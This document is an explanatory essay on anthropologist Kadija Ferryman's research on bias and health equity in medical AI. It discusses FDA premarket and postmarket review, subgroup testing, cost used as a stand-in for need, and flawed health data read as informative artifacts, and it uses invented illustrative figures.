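# Kadija Ferryman on regulating and governing medical AI for health equity

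## Ferryman's starting point: bias in health data, 2018

Kadija Ferryman is an anthropologist who studies race, ethics and policy in health technology. She has a bachelor's degree in anthropology from Yale and a doctorate from the New School for Social Research. Before finishing her doctorate, she was a policy researcher at the Urban Institute, where, according to Response-ability.tech's *Dr Kadija Ferryman*, she studied how the redevelopment of public housing affected children, families and older adults. She then joined Data & Society, a research institute in New York, as a postdoctoral scholar and led the project behind Ferryman and Pitcan's *Fairness in Precision Medicine* (2018). After a post at New York University's engineering school, she moved to Johns Hopkins University, where, according to Data & Society's *Kadija Ferryman*, she is core faculty at the Berman Institute of Bioethics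 and an assistant professor of health policy and management.

Ferryman's work on medical AI starts from the problem that the software learns from the records of past patients, who did not all get the same care. A health disparity is a difference in health or care between population groups that is linked to social disadvantage. A typical example is the higher death rates of racial minorities in the United States from breast and prostate cancer. Old people also get more cancer than young people, but that difference is not considered a disparity. Health equity is the aim that everyone has a fair chance of good health, which requires removing the avoidable disparities. Ferryman asks whether AI will help with that or make it harder, and who should make sure it helps.

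### How a medical AI tool learns from records

To build a tool that predicts septic shock, developers collect the records of past patients and label each one according to whether septic shock occurred. A learning algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside a model until its predictions, made from the rest of the record (age, diagnoses, test results), match the labels as closely as possible. A hospital can then enter a new patient's record and get back a probability of septic shock.

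A medical model has only the data that people typed or machines logged, and the labels in that data can be less reliable than they look. Jake Marcus, a Google software engineer whom Ferryman and Pitcan interviewed, pointed out that doctors disagree about the definition of sepsis. Even the date of admission varies, because hospitals count admission from different moments. Marcus's team agreed on such definitions with doctors before training a model, and he acknowledged that another team might choose different ones.

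### What the FDA reviews

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. In *FDA Oversight*, Sandalow, Adams and Loud (2025) distinguish the software inside a physical machine, such as a handheld ultrasound scanner, from software as a medical device, which serves a medical purpose by itself.

Most of the FDA's control comes before sale, in premarket review. Many AI tools are classed as moderate-risk and go through 510(k) clearance. Suppose a startup builds a tool that spots lung nodules on CT scans. The startup looks for a "predicate", a device already on the market that does something similar. It then files performance data and validation studies to show that its tool is as safe and effective as the predicate. FDA reviewers may ask for more information or make the company narrow marketing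 claims that go beyond the evidence. If they find the two devices substantially equivalent, the FDA clears the new one, often without a clinical trial. Low- or moderate-risk devices with no predicate go through De Novo review instead. High-risk devices need full premarket approval, which requires much stronger clinical evidence.

Sandalow and colleagues list consistent performance across patient groups among the things FDA reviewers consider. But the FDA clears a device by comparing it with an older product, which does not establish that patients do better. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and journals for every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness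 or readmission. Such a search can miss studies, but it would have to miss a great many for such evaluations to be common.

Postmarket monitoring, which covers devices already in use, is weaker. Manufacturers and hospitals must report malfunctions, serious injuries and deaths to the FDA, which publishes the reports in a database, but events are underreported and the reports vary in quality. This system suits obvious failures, such as a pump that stops, but a model that misses slightly more cancers in one group of patients produces no single event that anyone would think to report. The FDA can order further surveillance of some moderate- and high-risk devices, but continuing requirements are less common for devices that came through 510(k).

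Parts of this system are still unfinished. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for public comment on how to evaluate and monitor devices that use generative AI. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency's priorities for the following year include finalising its guidance on AI devices across their life cycle. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026), the nonprofit ECRI was looking in November for hospitals to help it develop a framework for evaluating AI devices after deployment, and it says it will do this work with the FDA.

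### Hospital software outside FDA review

Much hospital software never reaches the FDA. Tools for scheduling, billing or transcribing notes usually have no medical purpose in the legal sense, and the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some clinical software from the definition of a device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's current guidance on that exclusion, sets out four conditions, all of which the software must meet. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information, such as a chart or a clinical guideline. It must support or offer recommendations to a health professional. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

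Standard order sets, drug-interaction alerts, reminders about cancer screening and ranked lists of treatment options can all fall outside the FDA's device rules. The rules do cover software that reads scans, and they cover alarms for sepsis or stroke because a clinician has no time to check the reasoning. The FDA does not intend to enforce the rules when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is a tool that estimates the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same tool predicted an event within 24 hours, it would remain under FDA oversight.

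The middle category is new. The law firm Covington's summary, *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), describes it as a softening of the 2022 version, which critics said held back useful software by adding conditions that were not in the statute. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres build and use themselves, because neither commercial device regulation nor an absence of regulation fits them.

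Software that analyzes images or signals stays under FDA review, but software that uses text and numbers from the patient's chart can fall outside it. This matters for Ferryman's argument because her first study found chart data to be the most troublesome kind.

### *Fairness in Precision Medicine*

Precision medicine aims to combine many kinds of data about a person, from genes to housing and air quality, into advice for that individual. Ferryman and Pitcan spent a year on an exploratory study of how bias might enter it. Ferryman led the project jointly with the technology scholar danah boyd, according to the Center for the Study of Social Difference's *Kadija Ferryman* (2023). The study drew on conferences, documents and a map of the main research programmes, but mainly on 21 interviews with biomedical researchers, bioethicists, technologists and patient advocates. The interviews took place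 between May and September 2017 and lasted 45 to 90 minutes each. The interviewers did not define "bias" because they wanted to hear what each person meant by it.

Much of what they heard was about the data. Some interviewees expected genetics to crowd out other causes of disease because genetic data are easy to get. Others distrusted electronic health records, which hospitals use for billing as much as for care. Lisa Parker, a bioethicist, noted that people without access to health care leave no records at all. Christy Collins, whose daughter has a rare syndrome, said that some of the features that identify it never enter the chart because they are not medical problems.

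Karriem Watson, a researcher who recruits minority patients for studies, gave the most detailed example. American guidelines for lung cancer screening were based on a trial of 53,000 people, four per cent of whom were African American. The guidelines required a heavy smoking history, and Watson found that most of the people he saw in community screening did not qualify, although their communities had more of the disease. Ferryman and Pitcan added that people who do not qualify get no scan, so their records lack scan results, and later research that uses those records has the same gap.

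Some interviewees doubted that recruiting more people from the missing groups would be enough. Paul Glimcher, a neuroscientist, gave the example of Project Baseline, a large study run by Google's parent company. He said the study could meet a target for African American participants by recruiting in Palo Alto, a wealthy Californian city, and still learn little about African Americans elsewhere. The Baseline team answered that it was also recruiting in Los Angeles and North Carolina and was building community engagement teams with its university partners.

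In the report, Ferryman and Pitcan called algorithmic bias "not a major issue now" in precision medicine, but one to take seriously before it spread. They added that algorithmic methods could also expose bias in care, as researchers had already used them to do for end-of-life treatment.

A second group of worries would remain even with perfect data. Parker imagined a government making social support conditional on people's health risks, much as employers' wellness programmes already reward workers for lowering theirs. Federal law forbids some uses of genetic information, but it does not cover life insurers. Arthur Caplan, another bioethicist, feared that tailored advice would lead people to blame individuals for disease and leave the food industry alone. Shawneequa Callier, a health researcher and lawyer, saw a possibility that data on people's surroundings would instead make the environmental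 causes of illness harder to ignore. The benefits might also go mainly to people who already do well. Bradford Hesse of the National Cancer Institute expected patients who struggle with numbers to make bad decisions if doctors presented risks poorly.

Ferryman and Pitcan based the study on 21 interviews. They found interviewees through their professional networks, stopped while new interviews were still adding themes, and spoke to only two patient advocates. They said that they had gathered perceptions of risk and had not identified actual harms. The study is good evidence that informed people saw these problems in 2017, and it describes a plausible mechanism for several of them, but it cannot show how often any of them harms patients.

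### The 2018 editorial with Robert Winn

In November 2018 Ferryman and Robert Winn, a physician and cancer-centre director at the University of Illinois, used some of this material in a call to action, an editorial in The Cancer Letter titled *Artificial intelligence can entrench disparities*. It proposed three principles. The first is to put health equity at the forefront of medical AI projects. Ferryman and Winn found Google's partnerships with academic hospitals promising but saw no explicit concern for health equity in them. The second is to address algorithmic bias by including marginalised groups in the data, involving the people affected and hiring more diverse engineers. They noted that Apple's Health app had no menstrual tracking until 2015. The third is to collect non-biological data, such as environmental records, because cancer arises from genes and surroundings together.

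Ferryman and Winn wanted humans in the loop to check the data and interpret a model's output, but they doubted that this would be enough. If a model suggests that patients from a certain group will not keep to their treatment, and the doctor already believes it, the doctor will take the suggestion as confirmation when it should be a warning. They cited no measurement of how often this happens. Still, their concern is a problem for the Cures Act exclusion, which relies on a professional who can check the software's reasoning. The FDA discusses automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestion, and treats urgency as what makes it worse, but extra time does little to help a doctor who shares the model's mistake.

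The editorial's best example is a dataset with plenty of Black patients, more of whom were diagnosed with cancer late because of historical inequities. Ferryman and Winn warned that an analyst who ignores this history could draw false conclusions about cancer in Black populations. They gave no figures, so the ones below are invented to show how this could happen. In this example, the disease is identical in everyone, and 90 per cent of patients survive five years after an early diagnosis and 30 per cent after a late one.

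| Group | Early diagnosis | Late diagnosis | Alive after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 white patients | 800 | 200 | 780 |
| 1,000 Black patients | 500 | 500 | 600 |

A model trained on race and survival, without the stage at diagnosis, predicts that 22 per cent of white patients and 40 per cent of Black patients will die. Its data contain no sign of delay, so the difference appears to come from race, and a careless reader will conclude that the cancer is more aggressive in Black patients. Doubling the number of Black patients only makes the 40 per cent estimate more precise. A Black woman whose doctor caught the tumour early has a true risk of 10 per cent, but the model still predicts 40 per cent. If clinics then end the delays, the model will continue to predict deaths that no longer happen.

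Adding the stage at diagnosis removes the gap in this simplified example. In practice, stages are broad, and a patient who waited longer may be at the worse end of the same stage, so some of the effect of delay can still be mistaken for biology. The most helpful records would be those of the delay itself, such as the date of the first symptom, the referral or a lapse in insurance. This gives Ferryman and Winn's third principle a more practical use than the editorial claimed for it. Cancers may still differ between populations, but a dataset of this kind cannot settle the matter, however many people are in it. Ferryman later developed this idea into her view of flawed health data as artifacts, records of past practices and social conditions that deserve study in their own right.

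Whether the model in this example looks fair also depends on the test. It looks perfect when predicted deaths are compared with actual deaths in each racial group, since it forecasts 400 deaths among the Black patients and 400 die. But the model would predict survival for every individual, because survival is more likely in both groups, and it would be wrong for 220 white patients and 400 Black patients. It therefore looks unfair by a count of wrong predictions. Neither test reveals the delay. The editorial calls for attention to bias but doesn't choose between such measures or set a threshold for any of them.

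The Cancer Letter editorial does not specify who should do the checking either. Ferryman and Pitcan had called for "policy and regulation" to stop others from using precision medicine to surveil and marginalise vulnerable people, but they named no agency. The editorial addressed the field at large, and its boldest suggestion was to ask "whether some of these interventions should be developed at all", given that cheaper, low-tech measures might work just as well. The 510(k) route does not address that question, because it compares a new device with an older one, not with low-tech measures such as a screening van or longer clinic hours. By 2020 Ferryman had named a regulator, arguing in an article that the FDA should look for disparities when it reviews medical software.

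## The 2020 case for checking disparities in FDA review, and what followed

The FDA reviews most devices once, before sale, but software that learns can keep changing afterwards. The FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a discussion paper of April 2019, addressed this problem. Ferryman's 2020 article responded to that paper.

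### The 2019 plan for software that changes

The FDA distinguished "locked" algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input, from adaptive ones, which keep learning from real-world use. The AI devices it had allowed onto the market were typically locked. A company that wanted to retrain one on new data would often have to file again. The FDA acknowledged that it had not designed its rules for software that adapts continuously.

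It proposed that companies submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. One part would list the changes the manufacturer expected to make, such as to the tool's accuracy or the kinds of data it takes in. The other would set out, step by step, the data and procedures for making each change safely. Once the FDA had accepted the plan, the company could make the changes it covered and would only need to keep a record of them. Changes outside the plan would go back to the agency. Some changes would be too large for any plan. For example, a company could not use one to turn a tool that uses skin images to manage the healing of scars into one that diagnoses melanoma.

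The change plan was part of a wider scheme in which developers would follow "good machine learning practice", such as using data relevant to the clinical problem and keeping training data separate from test data. Manufacturers would also track how their tools performed in real use and report to the FDA periodically, although the agency warned that it might need new powers from Congress to carry this out fully.

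The FDA considered patients for whom evidence was lacking. A manufacturer could plan to extend a tool to a new population if it also planned to collect data and test the tool in that population. But the American Medical Association complained in a letter to the agency that the word "bias" appeared nowhere in the paper. It also objected that the list of good practices left out patient outcomes, and that the FDA's risk categories ignored whether a human could intervene. Robeznieks summarised the letter in *FDA must guard against bias in AI, focus on patient outcomes*.

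### Ferryman's reply

Ferryman (2020), in *Addressing health disparities in the Food and Drug Administration's artificial intelligence*, argued that good machine learning practice and the oversight of software as a medical device should include a focus on health disparities. Using the FDA's own framework, she argued that attention to disparities in both premarket and postmarket review can help anticipate and mitigate group harms. These harms fall on members of a population group, and an overall average can hide them. Ferryman also thought the new tools could help reduce disparities.

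Her proposal is modest in one respect because it uses stages of review that the FDA had already described. MedTech Dive reported that a group of other academics later went further, asking for a separate regulatory process for AI devices, with a panel of experts in "algorithmic justice and healthcare equity" to develop benchmarks for bias.

The table shows how checks for disparities could fit into the 2019 scheme. The right-hand column is an illustration, not Ferryman's own list.

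| Stage | What the FDA proposed in 2019 | A possible check for disparities |
|---|---|---|
| Good machine learning practice | Use relevant data that generalise to the intended use | Record which patients are missing and how their care differed |
| Premarket review | Show that the device is safe and effective; submit a plan for changes | Report accuracy for each group; rule out changes that make it worse for any group |
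| Postmarket monitoring | Track real-world performance and report it | Report it by group, and look for the cases the tool missed |

### What an average can hide

All of these checks depend on subgroup performance, a tool's accuracy measured separately for each population group. In an invented example that is not Ferryman's, a company tests a disease-detection tool on 1,000 people who have the disease. The tool's sensitivity is the share of those cases it finds.

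| Group | Cases | Found | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 828 | 72 | 92% |
| B | 100 | 72 | 28 | 72% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |

If the company reports only the bottom row, the tool looks good, even though it is three and a half times as likely to miss a patient in group B as one in group A. The 90 per cent also depends on the mix of patients. In a hospital where group B makes up 60 per cent of the cases, the same tool would find only 80 per cent of all cases.

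Small subgroups give weak estimates, as is commonly objected, but here there is little doubt that a gap exists, even though its size is uncertain. With 100 cases, group B's estimate of 72 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 63 to 80 per cent. Group A's interval is about 90 to 94 per cent, so the two do not overlap.

The objection is much stronger when there are fewer cases. If the company had tested only ten people from group B and the tool had found eight, the interval would run from about 49 to 94 per cent, which includes group A's figure. Even a tool that truly finds 92 per cent of cases would miss two or more out of ten in about one test in five. A regulator could not conclude from such a result that the tool is worse for group B, or that it is equally good. I think the sensible response is to report the number of cases and the interval next to the estimate, and to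 treat a very wide interval as a reason to collect more data.

Better data cost money. To estimate a sensitivity of about 72 per cent to within five percentage points, the company would need around 310 cases from group B. If one person in a hundred has the disease, finding that many cases by screening would mean testing about 31,000 people. Stored scans from patients with a known diagnosis are far cheaper, and the company can deliberately include a higher proportion from group B than the group's share of the population.

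Even after a large and careful test before sale, the tool would need monitoring. Suppose the company retrains it after release, under an approved change plan whose only target is overall sensitivity. The new version finds 846 of 900 cases in group A and 62 of 100 in group B. Overall sensitivity rises from 90 to 90.8 per cent, so the update passes, although the tool now misses ten more patients in group B. Locked software can also get worse for one group, for instance when a clinic that mostly serves that group buys a different scanner.

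Monitoring can also overlook missed cases, because a hospital learns of one only if someone diagnoses the patient later, and people with poor access to care may never get that diagnosis. If only 14 of the 28 missed cases in group B come to light, the tool will appear to have found 72 of 86 cases, or 84 per cent, instead of 72 of 100. This overstatement is largest for the group with the worst follow-up. To avoid it, someone has to follow up a sample of patients the tool classified as healthy, which is more work than collecting complaints.

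### The FDA's response, 2021 to 2026

The FDA soon began to discuss bias in public. Jercich reported in *FDA highlights the need to address bias in AI* that officials stressed the need for diverse training data at a meeting of the agency's patient advisory committee. In its 2021 action plan, the agency acknowledged the importance of diverse training data and of evaluating performance across subgroups, according to the textbook chapter *Regulatory Pathways and FDA Submissions*. This change is hard to credit to Ferryman's article because the American Medical Association had already raised the matter directly with the agency.

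Also in 2021, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts released ten principles of good machine learning practice, which include representative datasets and monitoring after deployment, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. The principles address part of Ferryman's concern, but only in general terms. A representative dataset also doesn't guarantee equal performance across groups. The test in the example above was representative if group B makes up a tenth of all patients with the disease.

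The FDA's guidance on change plans progressed faster than its guidance on bias. The agency finalised the change plan guidance in December 2024, as RAPS (2024) reported, and issued a further version in August 2025. Manufacturers can now update an AI device without a new application for each change the plan covers, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

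The FDA's main document on bias, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft. Issued on 7 January 2025, it contains nonbinding recommendations for the whole life of a device. According to Mondaq's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient*, the agency recommends that companies validate a device on data from different sites than the training data and plan their subgroup analysis in advance. Otherwise, a company could choose its subgroups after seeing the results and leave out those with poor results. The draft also covers monitoring models for declining accuracy.

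In April 2026 Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, said that developers must train all AI algorithms on data that reflect the intended patients, and should validate them in that population. Her wording was firmer than a nonbinding draft can support. MedTech Dive (2026), which reported the remarks, also noted that staff cuts in 2025 had affected the centre's AI experts, although some got their jobs back.

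The FDA had placed the final version of the guidance on the second tier of its priorities for fiscal 2026. In October 2026 it moved the guidance to the top tier for fiscal 2027, Taylor reported. Almost two years after the draft was published, the guidance was still not final. These priorities are goals for the next twelve months, and the agency can miss them.

Ferryman returned to the subject in an interview study with Odia Kane, a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins. In *Perspectives on healthcare artificial intelligence policy from health equity professionals*, Ferryman and Kane (2026) compared their interviewees' concerns with the FDA's guidance. They noted that early guidance did not mention AI bias, health equity or health disparities. They found that the most recent guidance addresses bias and representative data but does not mention collaboration among stakeholders or how economic issues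 might affect the testing, use and monitoring of medical AI.

The gap on collaboration is easier for the FDA to fill, since it could recommend that companies consult patients and clinics when they choose subgroups or plan monitoring. Economic effects fit less well in a document about whether a device works, because the FDA can ask whether a small clinic can run a tool safely but does not control the clinic's funding.

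The FDA is working on separate rules for generative AI, and its August 2026 discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The proposed framework ranks risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The first criterion addresses the American Medical Association's earlier complaint about human intervention. Neither criterion measures how errors are spread across patient groups, so the FDA would have to include subgroup testing in the evidence it asks for.

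### What device filings disclose

Outsiders mostly have to judge the FDA's practice from the summaries it publishes when it clears a device. *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices*, by Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, reviewed 692 devices cleared through 510(k), and another review covered 691. Published figures for the share of devices without demographic data range from 77.9 to 95.5 per cent. Different definitions could produce a gap that large, so each percentage should be quoted with the definition it uses. For example, a summary that gives the patients' ages and sexes but not their race counts as reporting demographic data under a loose definition and as incomplete under a strict one.

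Either figure would mean that a hospital can learn little from most summaries about who was in the test. The company may still have collected the data, because it can give FDA reviewers more than appears in the public summary. Demographic data alone also don't show how well a tool works for each group. A company could report in its summary that a tenth of the test patients came from group B but omit that the tool found only 72 per cent of their cases.

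Evidence from after release is even scarcer. Lunde could link 34 devices to a registered prospective trial, which leaves little material for comparing outcomes between groups. According to *The illusion of safety*, manufacturers do their own postmarket monitoring, but outsiders can see little of how they do it or whether it works. A hospital will often have to test for itself how a tool performs on its own patients.

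### Safety, effectiveness and cost

The FDA's legal test is whether a device is safe and effective, and a critic can fairly say that equality is a different matter. The law article *Introducing a Fairness Checkpoint for Data Quality and Evidence During Regulatory Review* discusses how fairness relates to the agency's main duty. The two often overlap, because a tool that misses 28 per cent of cases in one group may not be effective for that group. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *FDA Review Can Limit Bias Risks in Medical Devices Using Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the FDA could reject a device whose risks to a subgroup outweighed its benefits, but at that time it could encourage but not require companies to submit subgroup data.

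A tool that helps both groups, but one more than the other, is a harder case. Suppose that doctors working alone find 70 per cent of cases in group A and 65 per cent in group B, and that with the tool they find 92 and 72 per cent. Both groups are better off, but the gap has grown from five points to twenty. The tool would pass a test that weighed benefits against risks but fail one that forbade any increase in disparities. If it were blocked for that reason, doctors would miss seven more cases in every hundred in group B.

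In that case, both blocking the tool and clearing it based on the average seem wrong. The FDA could require a label with each group's figures, so doctors know a negative result is less reliable in group B and can order another test. Pew Charitable Trusts also favoured listing potential disparities on product labels. The FDA could also make improvement for group B part of the change plan. The 510(k) route makes this harder, because a new device can look equivalent to an older one that has the same gap.

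Cost is another serious objection, for patients as well as businesses. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. One of Ferryman and Kane's interviewees, who favoured more regulation, worried that companies would pass the costs on to their customers. Hospitals with little money might then be unable to afford the fairer tools, even though their patients are often the people the rules should help.

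Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) proposes the cheaper approach of inspecting device performance only where there are objective concerns about the consistency of a device's output. This would spare most manufacturers, but a concern about a particular patient group will not arise until someone has counted that group's cases separately. A workable compromise would be to ask every company for subgroup results before sale and reserve the expensive follow-up for devices that show a large gap between groups or had too few cases to tell.

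## Why representative data are not enough: the arguments of 2021 to 2024

A company can report a tool's accuracy for every patient group and still miss a serious problem if the tool accurately predicts the wrong thing. Between 2021 and 2024 Ferryman wrote, alone and with co-authors, about the choices developers make before anyone can test a tool's accuracy.

### Five stages of building a model

In *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care*, Chen, Pierson and colleagues (2020) divide the development of a medical model into five stages and ask which patients might lose out at each one. Ferryman co-wrote the review with five others, and Annual Reviews published it in 2021. Its main example is that Black mothers in the United States die in childbirth three times as often as white mothers.

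The work starts with choosing a problem, and funders strongly influence that choice. Sickle cell disease and cystic fibrosis are genetic disorders of similar severity. Sickle cell disease is more common in Black patients and cystic fibrosis in white patients, yet the National Institutes of Health spends 3.4 times as much per patient on cystic fibrosis. Maternal mortality is also understudied.

Next, developers collect data. One model for predicting acute kidney injury was trained on the records of 703,782 adults, only about 6 per cent of them women, and performed worse for women. Recruiting more women might help, but other gaps have causes outside a research team's control. Autism diagnoses among Hispanic children in California fell after federal policies required hospitals to verify citizenship. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention withholds a county's figures to protect privacy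 when fewer than ten people there died of a condition, which makes it harder to learn what drives maternal deaths.

Developers must also define the outcome that the model will predict. Women with acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks, can have different symptoms from men and often receive care later. If the model's labels come from doctors' notes, patients whose diagnosis was missed will be labeled as not having the syndrome.

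While building the algorithm, developers can mistake the effect of a treatment for a fact about a disease. In a well-known case, models predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Those with asthma had survived more often because the hospital treated them more aggressively. Chen and colleagues have a similar worry about a score that predicts whether a woman who has had a caesarean can give birth vaginally. The score lowers the predicted chance of success for Black and Hispanic women because earlier studies found a correlation between race or ethnicity and success, though its cause is not well understood.

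The review calls for audits of models in use that check for specific harms in each group, and for health equity audits to be part of postmarket evaluation. It also notes that no external body audits the performance of clinical staff. A hospital may therefore have no figures on its own doctors to compare with the model's.

The review gives a team no way to tell which of the five stages does the most harm in a particular tool, and few teams have time to investigate them all. In its most encouraging example, which used no AI, California reduced racial disparities in severe bleeding after childbirth by having hospitals weigh blood-soaked sponges, so that treatment followed the same rule for every woman. This supports the 2018 editorial's suggestion that cheap, low-tech measures might sometimes work just as well.

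### The prostate cancer tool

In a February 2022 essay for the University of Oslo, Ferryman described an online talk about a machine learning tool for detecting prostate cancer. Black men get the disease and die of it more often than white men, but the speaker had not mentioned disparities. Ferryman asked how the team had considered them and was told that the dataset was representative, with each racial and ethnic group present in proportion.

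Ferryman considered this a good start but not enough. Black men are less likely than white men to get a diagnostic MRI, and they wait longer between diagnosis and treatment. Some research has examined biological differences, but there is also evidence that Black and white men who receive similar care have similar outcomes. A dataset can therefore include the right number of Black men and still mostly record what happens to men who get worse care, as with the late diagnoses in the 2018 editorial. The exchange shows that the team's answer did not address the question, but not that the tool was flawed.

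Ferryman goes further in the essay and asks developers to stop calling datasets "biased". She prefers "political artifacts", meaning that health data reflect and shape systems of power. She quotes the writer Kinjal Dave, who argues that talk of bias draws attention to technologists' intentions and away from the power of the institutions they work for. To put this into practice, Ferryman wants anthropologists, sociologists and historians on the teams that design medical AI tools.

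The advice about staffing is more useful than the advice about vocabulary. Regulators need a word for a measurable gap in a tool's errors, and "bias" also has that meaning. Ferryman kept using the term, and her best-known article on the subject, published the following year, has "biased data" in its title.

### Three ways to frame the problem

Ferryman (2022), in *Framing Inequity in Health Technology*, compares three accounts of why digital health tools serve some groups worse. In the "digital divide" account, the cause is unequal access to and use of technology, and the remedy is better internet service and training. But some African American and Latino patients who are open to using an online portal fear that it will weaken their relationship with their doctor, a fear that faster internet will not remove.

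According to the "data bias" account, the problem is data that are missing or that developers misunderstand. More diverse data are sometimes the right remedy. In one case, a genetic test wrongly identified Black patients as carrying a marker for a heart condition, because the studies behind the test had included too few Black participants.

Ferryman adds a third account, racialization, which she defines as the creation and maintenance of racial hierarchies. It leads developers to ask what history the data reflect and whose expertise went into the tool. Her strongest example is New Jersey's guidelines for rationing ventilators, which used an organ-failure score. The score omits race but includes creatinine, a substance in the blood that can indicate kidney disease. Chronic conditions that raise creatinine are more common among Black people, partly because of structural racism, so the guidelines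 tended to give Black patients lower priority.

The guidelines could drop creatinine, but Ferryman compares fixing one biased tool after another to a game of Whac-A-Mole. A harder problem is that if kidney disease lowers a patient's chance of survival whatever its cause, a score without creatinine will predict survival less accurately. The choice is then between saving the most lives and refusing to penalise people for an illness that injustice helped to cause, and neither more data nor a better history of the data can settle it.

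### When spending stands in for need

The clearest case for Ferryman's argument is a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, and colleagues. They examined an Optum algorithm that helped to choose patients for extra care. According to Harrison's *How Bias Can Creep into Health Care Algorithms and Data* (2022), hospitals use similar algorithms to estimate the needs of more than 200 million people a year. No single entry in a medical record shows who will need the most care, so the algorithm predicted who would cost the most. On average, less money is spent on Black patients than on other patients who are equally ill, so the algorithm consistently underestimated Black patients' needs.

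The invented figures below show why ordinary testing can miss this. The hospital offers extra care to anyone whose predicted cost is at least $7,000 a year, and the model predicts every cost perfectly.

| Patient | Chronic conditions | Predicted and actual cost | Extra care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3 | $6,000 | No |
| White | 4 | $8,000 | Yes |
| Black | 4 | $6,000 | No |
| Black | 5 | $7,500 | Yes |

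A white patient qualifies with four conditions, but a Black patient needs five. More records from Black patients would not help, because the model already predicts their costs correctly. Subgroup testing would not reveal the problem either if the company compared predicted costs with actual costs, since the tool would score perfectly for both groups. Someone first has to ask whether cost is a good measure of need.

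Chen and colleagues suggest predicting another outcome, such as the number of chronic conditions. In the example, this would rank both patients with four conditions equally. But a record contains only diagnosed conditions. If doctors had missed one of the Black patient's four, the count would be three, and that patient would again rank below an equally ill white patient.

Unequal testing makes this a realistic worry. Smith (2024), in *Accounting for bias in medical data*, reports that researchers at the University of Michigan found Black patients less likely to receive tests for diagnosing severe diseases such as sepsis. Training data therefore label some sick Black patients as healthy. The researchers developed a way to correct for this, which is evidence against dismissing technical fixes as superficial, but they could do so only because they knew that testing had been unequal.

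To explain the lower spending, Ferryman emphasises discrimination by health care institutions, while Harrison lists income and access to care alongside poor treatment by doctors. A developer can replace the cost measure without knowing which cause is the largest, but a hospital that wants to end the disparity needs to know, because cheaper appointments will not help patients whose doctors dismiss their symptoms.

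### Data as artifacts

*Considering Biased Data as Informative Artifacts in AI-Assisted Health Care* (Ferryman, Mackintosh and Ghassemi, 2023), published in the New England Journal of Medicine, turned these ideas into a method. Maxine Mackintosh works at Genomics England and the Alan Turing Institute, and Marzyeh Ghassemi is a computer scientist at MIT who also co-wrote the 2021 review. The three argue that flawed health data can reveal the practices and beliefs that produced them, just as broken pots can help an archaeologist learn about a society. They therefore argue against the saying "garbage in, garbage out". The 2021 review had used "data artifact" in the ordinary technical sense of a flaw caused by equipment or technique, so the meaning of the term changed between the two works.

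The article compares a technical response with an artifact response to common data problems. The table follows AuntMinnie's *SIIM*, a report on a talk Ferryman gave in 2024.

| Problem | Technical response | Artifact response |
|---|---|---|
| Values adjusted for race | Correct the model's performance to allow for differences between groups | Ask why the adjustment exists, whether it has changed and how clinicians use it; then revise the problem or the model's assumptions |
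| Missing data | Collect more, estimate the missing values, or remove groups likely to have gaps | Ask why the data are missing; study undertreatment and exclusion; build new tools where necessary |

The two responses can work together. Ferryman said in the talk that developers should still try to fill gaps and build better datasets. In some cases the artifact response would prevent a harmful fix. For instance, removing a group because its records are incomplete makes the dataset tidier but leaves the tool untested on the people with the worst access to care.

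A study of knee pain that Harrison describes is good evidence that rethinking the problem can produce a better tool. Black patients often report more pain from arthritis than white patients, and doctors had attributed the difference to stress or other psychological causes. Researchers trained a model on X-rays labelled with patients' own reports of pain instead of radiologists' judgements. It predicted pain better than the doctors did and found physical signs in the knee that they had overlooked. The standards for reading these X-rays came from research on almost exclusively white patients. The study did not test whether a panel of historians and social scientists would help other teams question their labels.

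Ferryman also told Harrison that a model can be a starting point for finding bias in care. If it is less accurate for women or for people with public insurance, she said, that indicates unequal care. A gap in accuracy is a reason to investigate care, but it does not by itself show that care is unequal, because it could have other causes. The kidney injury model, for example, was less accurate for women after training on data that included few of them.

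The journal published a letter about the article that November. In *Informative Artifacts in AI-Assisted Care*, Azizi, Vedelli and Anand (2023) warned that tools trained on records without race and ethnicity data are inherently biased and likely to widen inequities. This is a fair warning against taking the archaeological comparison too literally. Archaeologists can take their time studying an artifact, but a hospital may already be using a model built on flawed data. The missing data also limit the artifact method, since researchers can hardly study how a hospital treated a group that its records do not identify.

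Another weakness for regulators is that the method produces no pass mark. An FDA reviewer can check whether a tool finds 72 or 92 per cent of cases in a group, but no comparable score exists for how well a company understands the history of its data. Two panels of experts could study the same records and recommend different changes. A company could also hold one meeting with a historian and describe it at length in its application.

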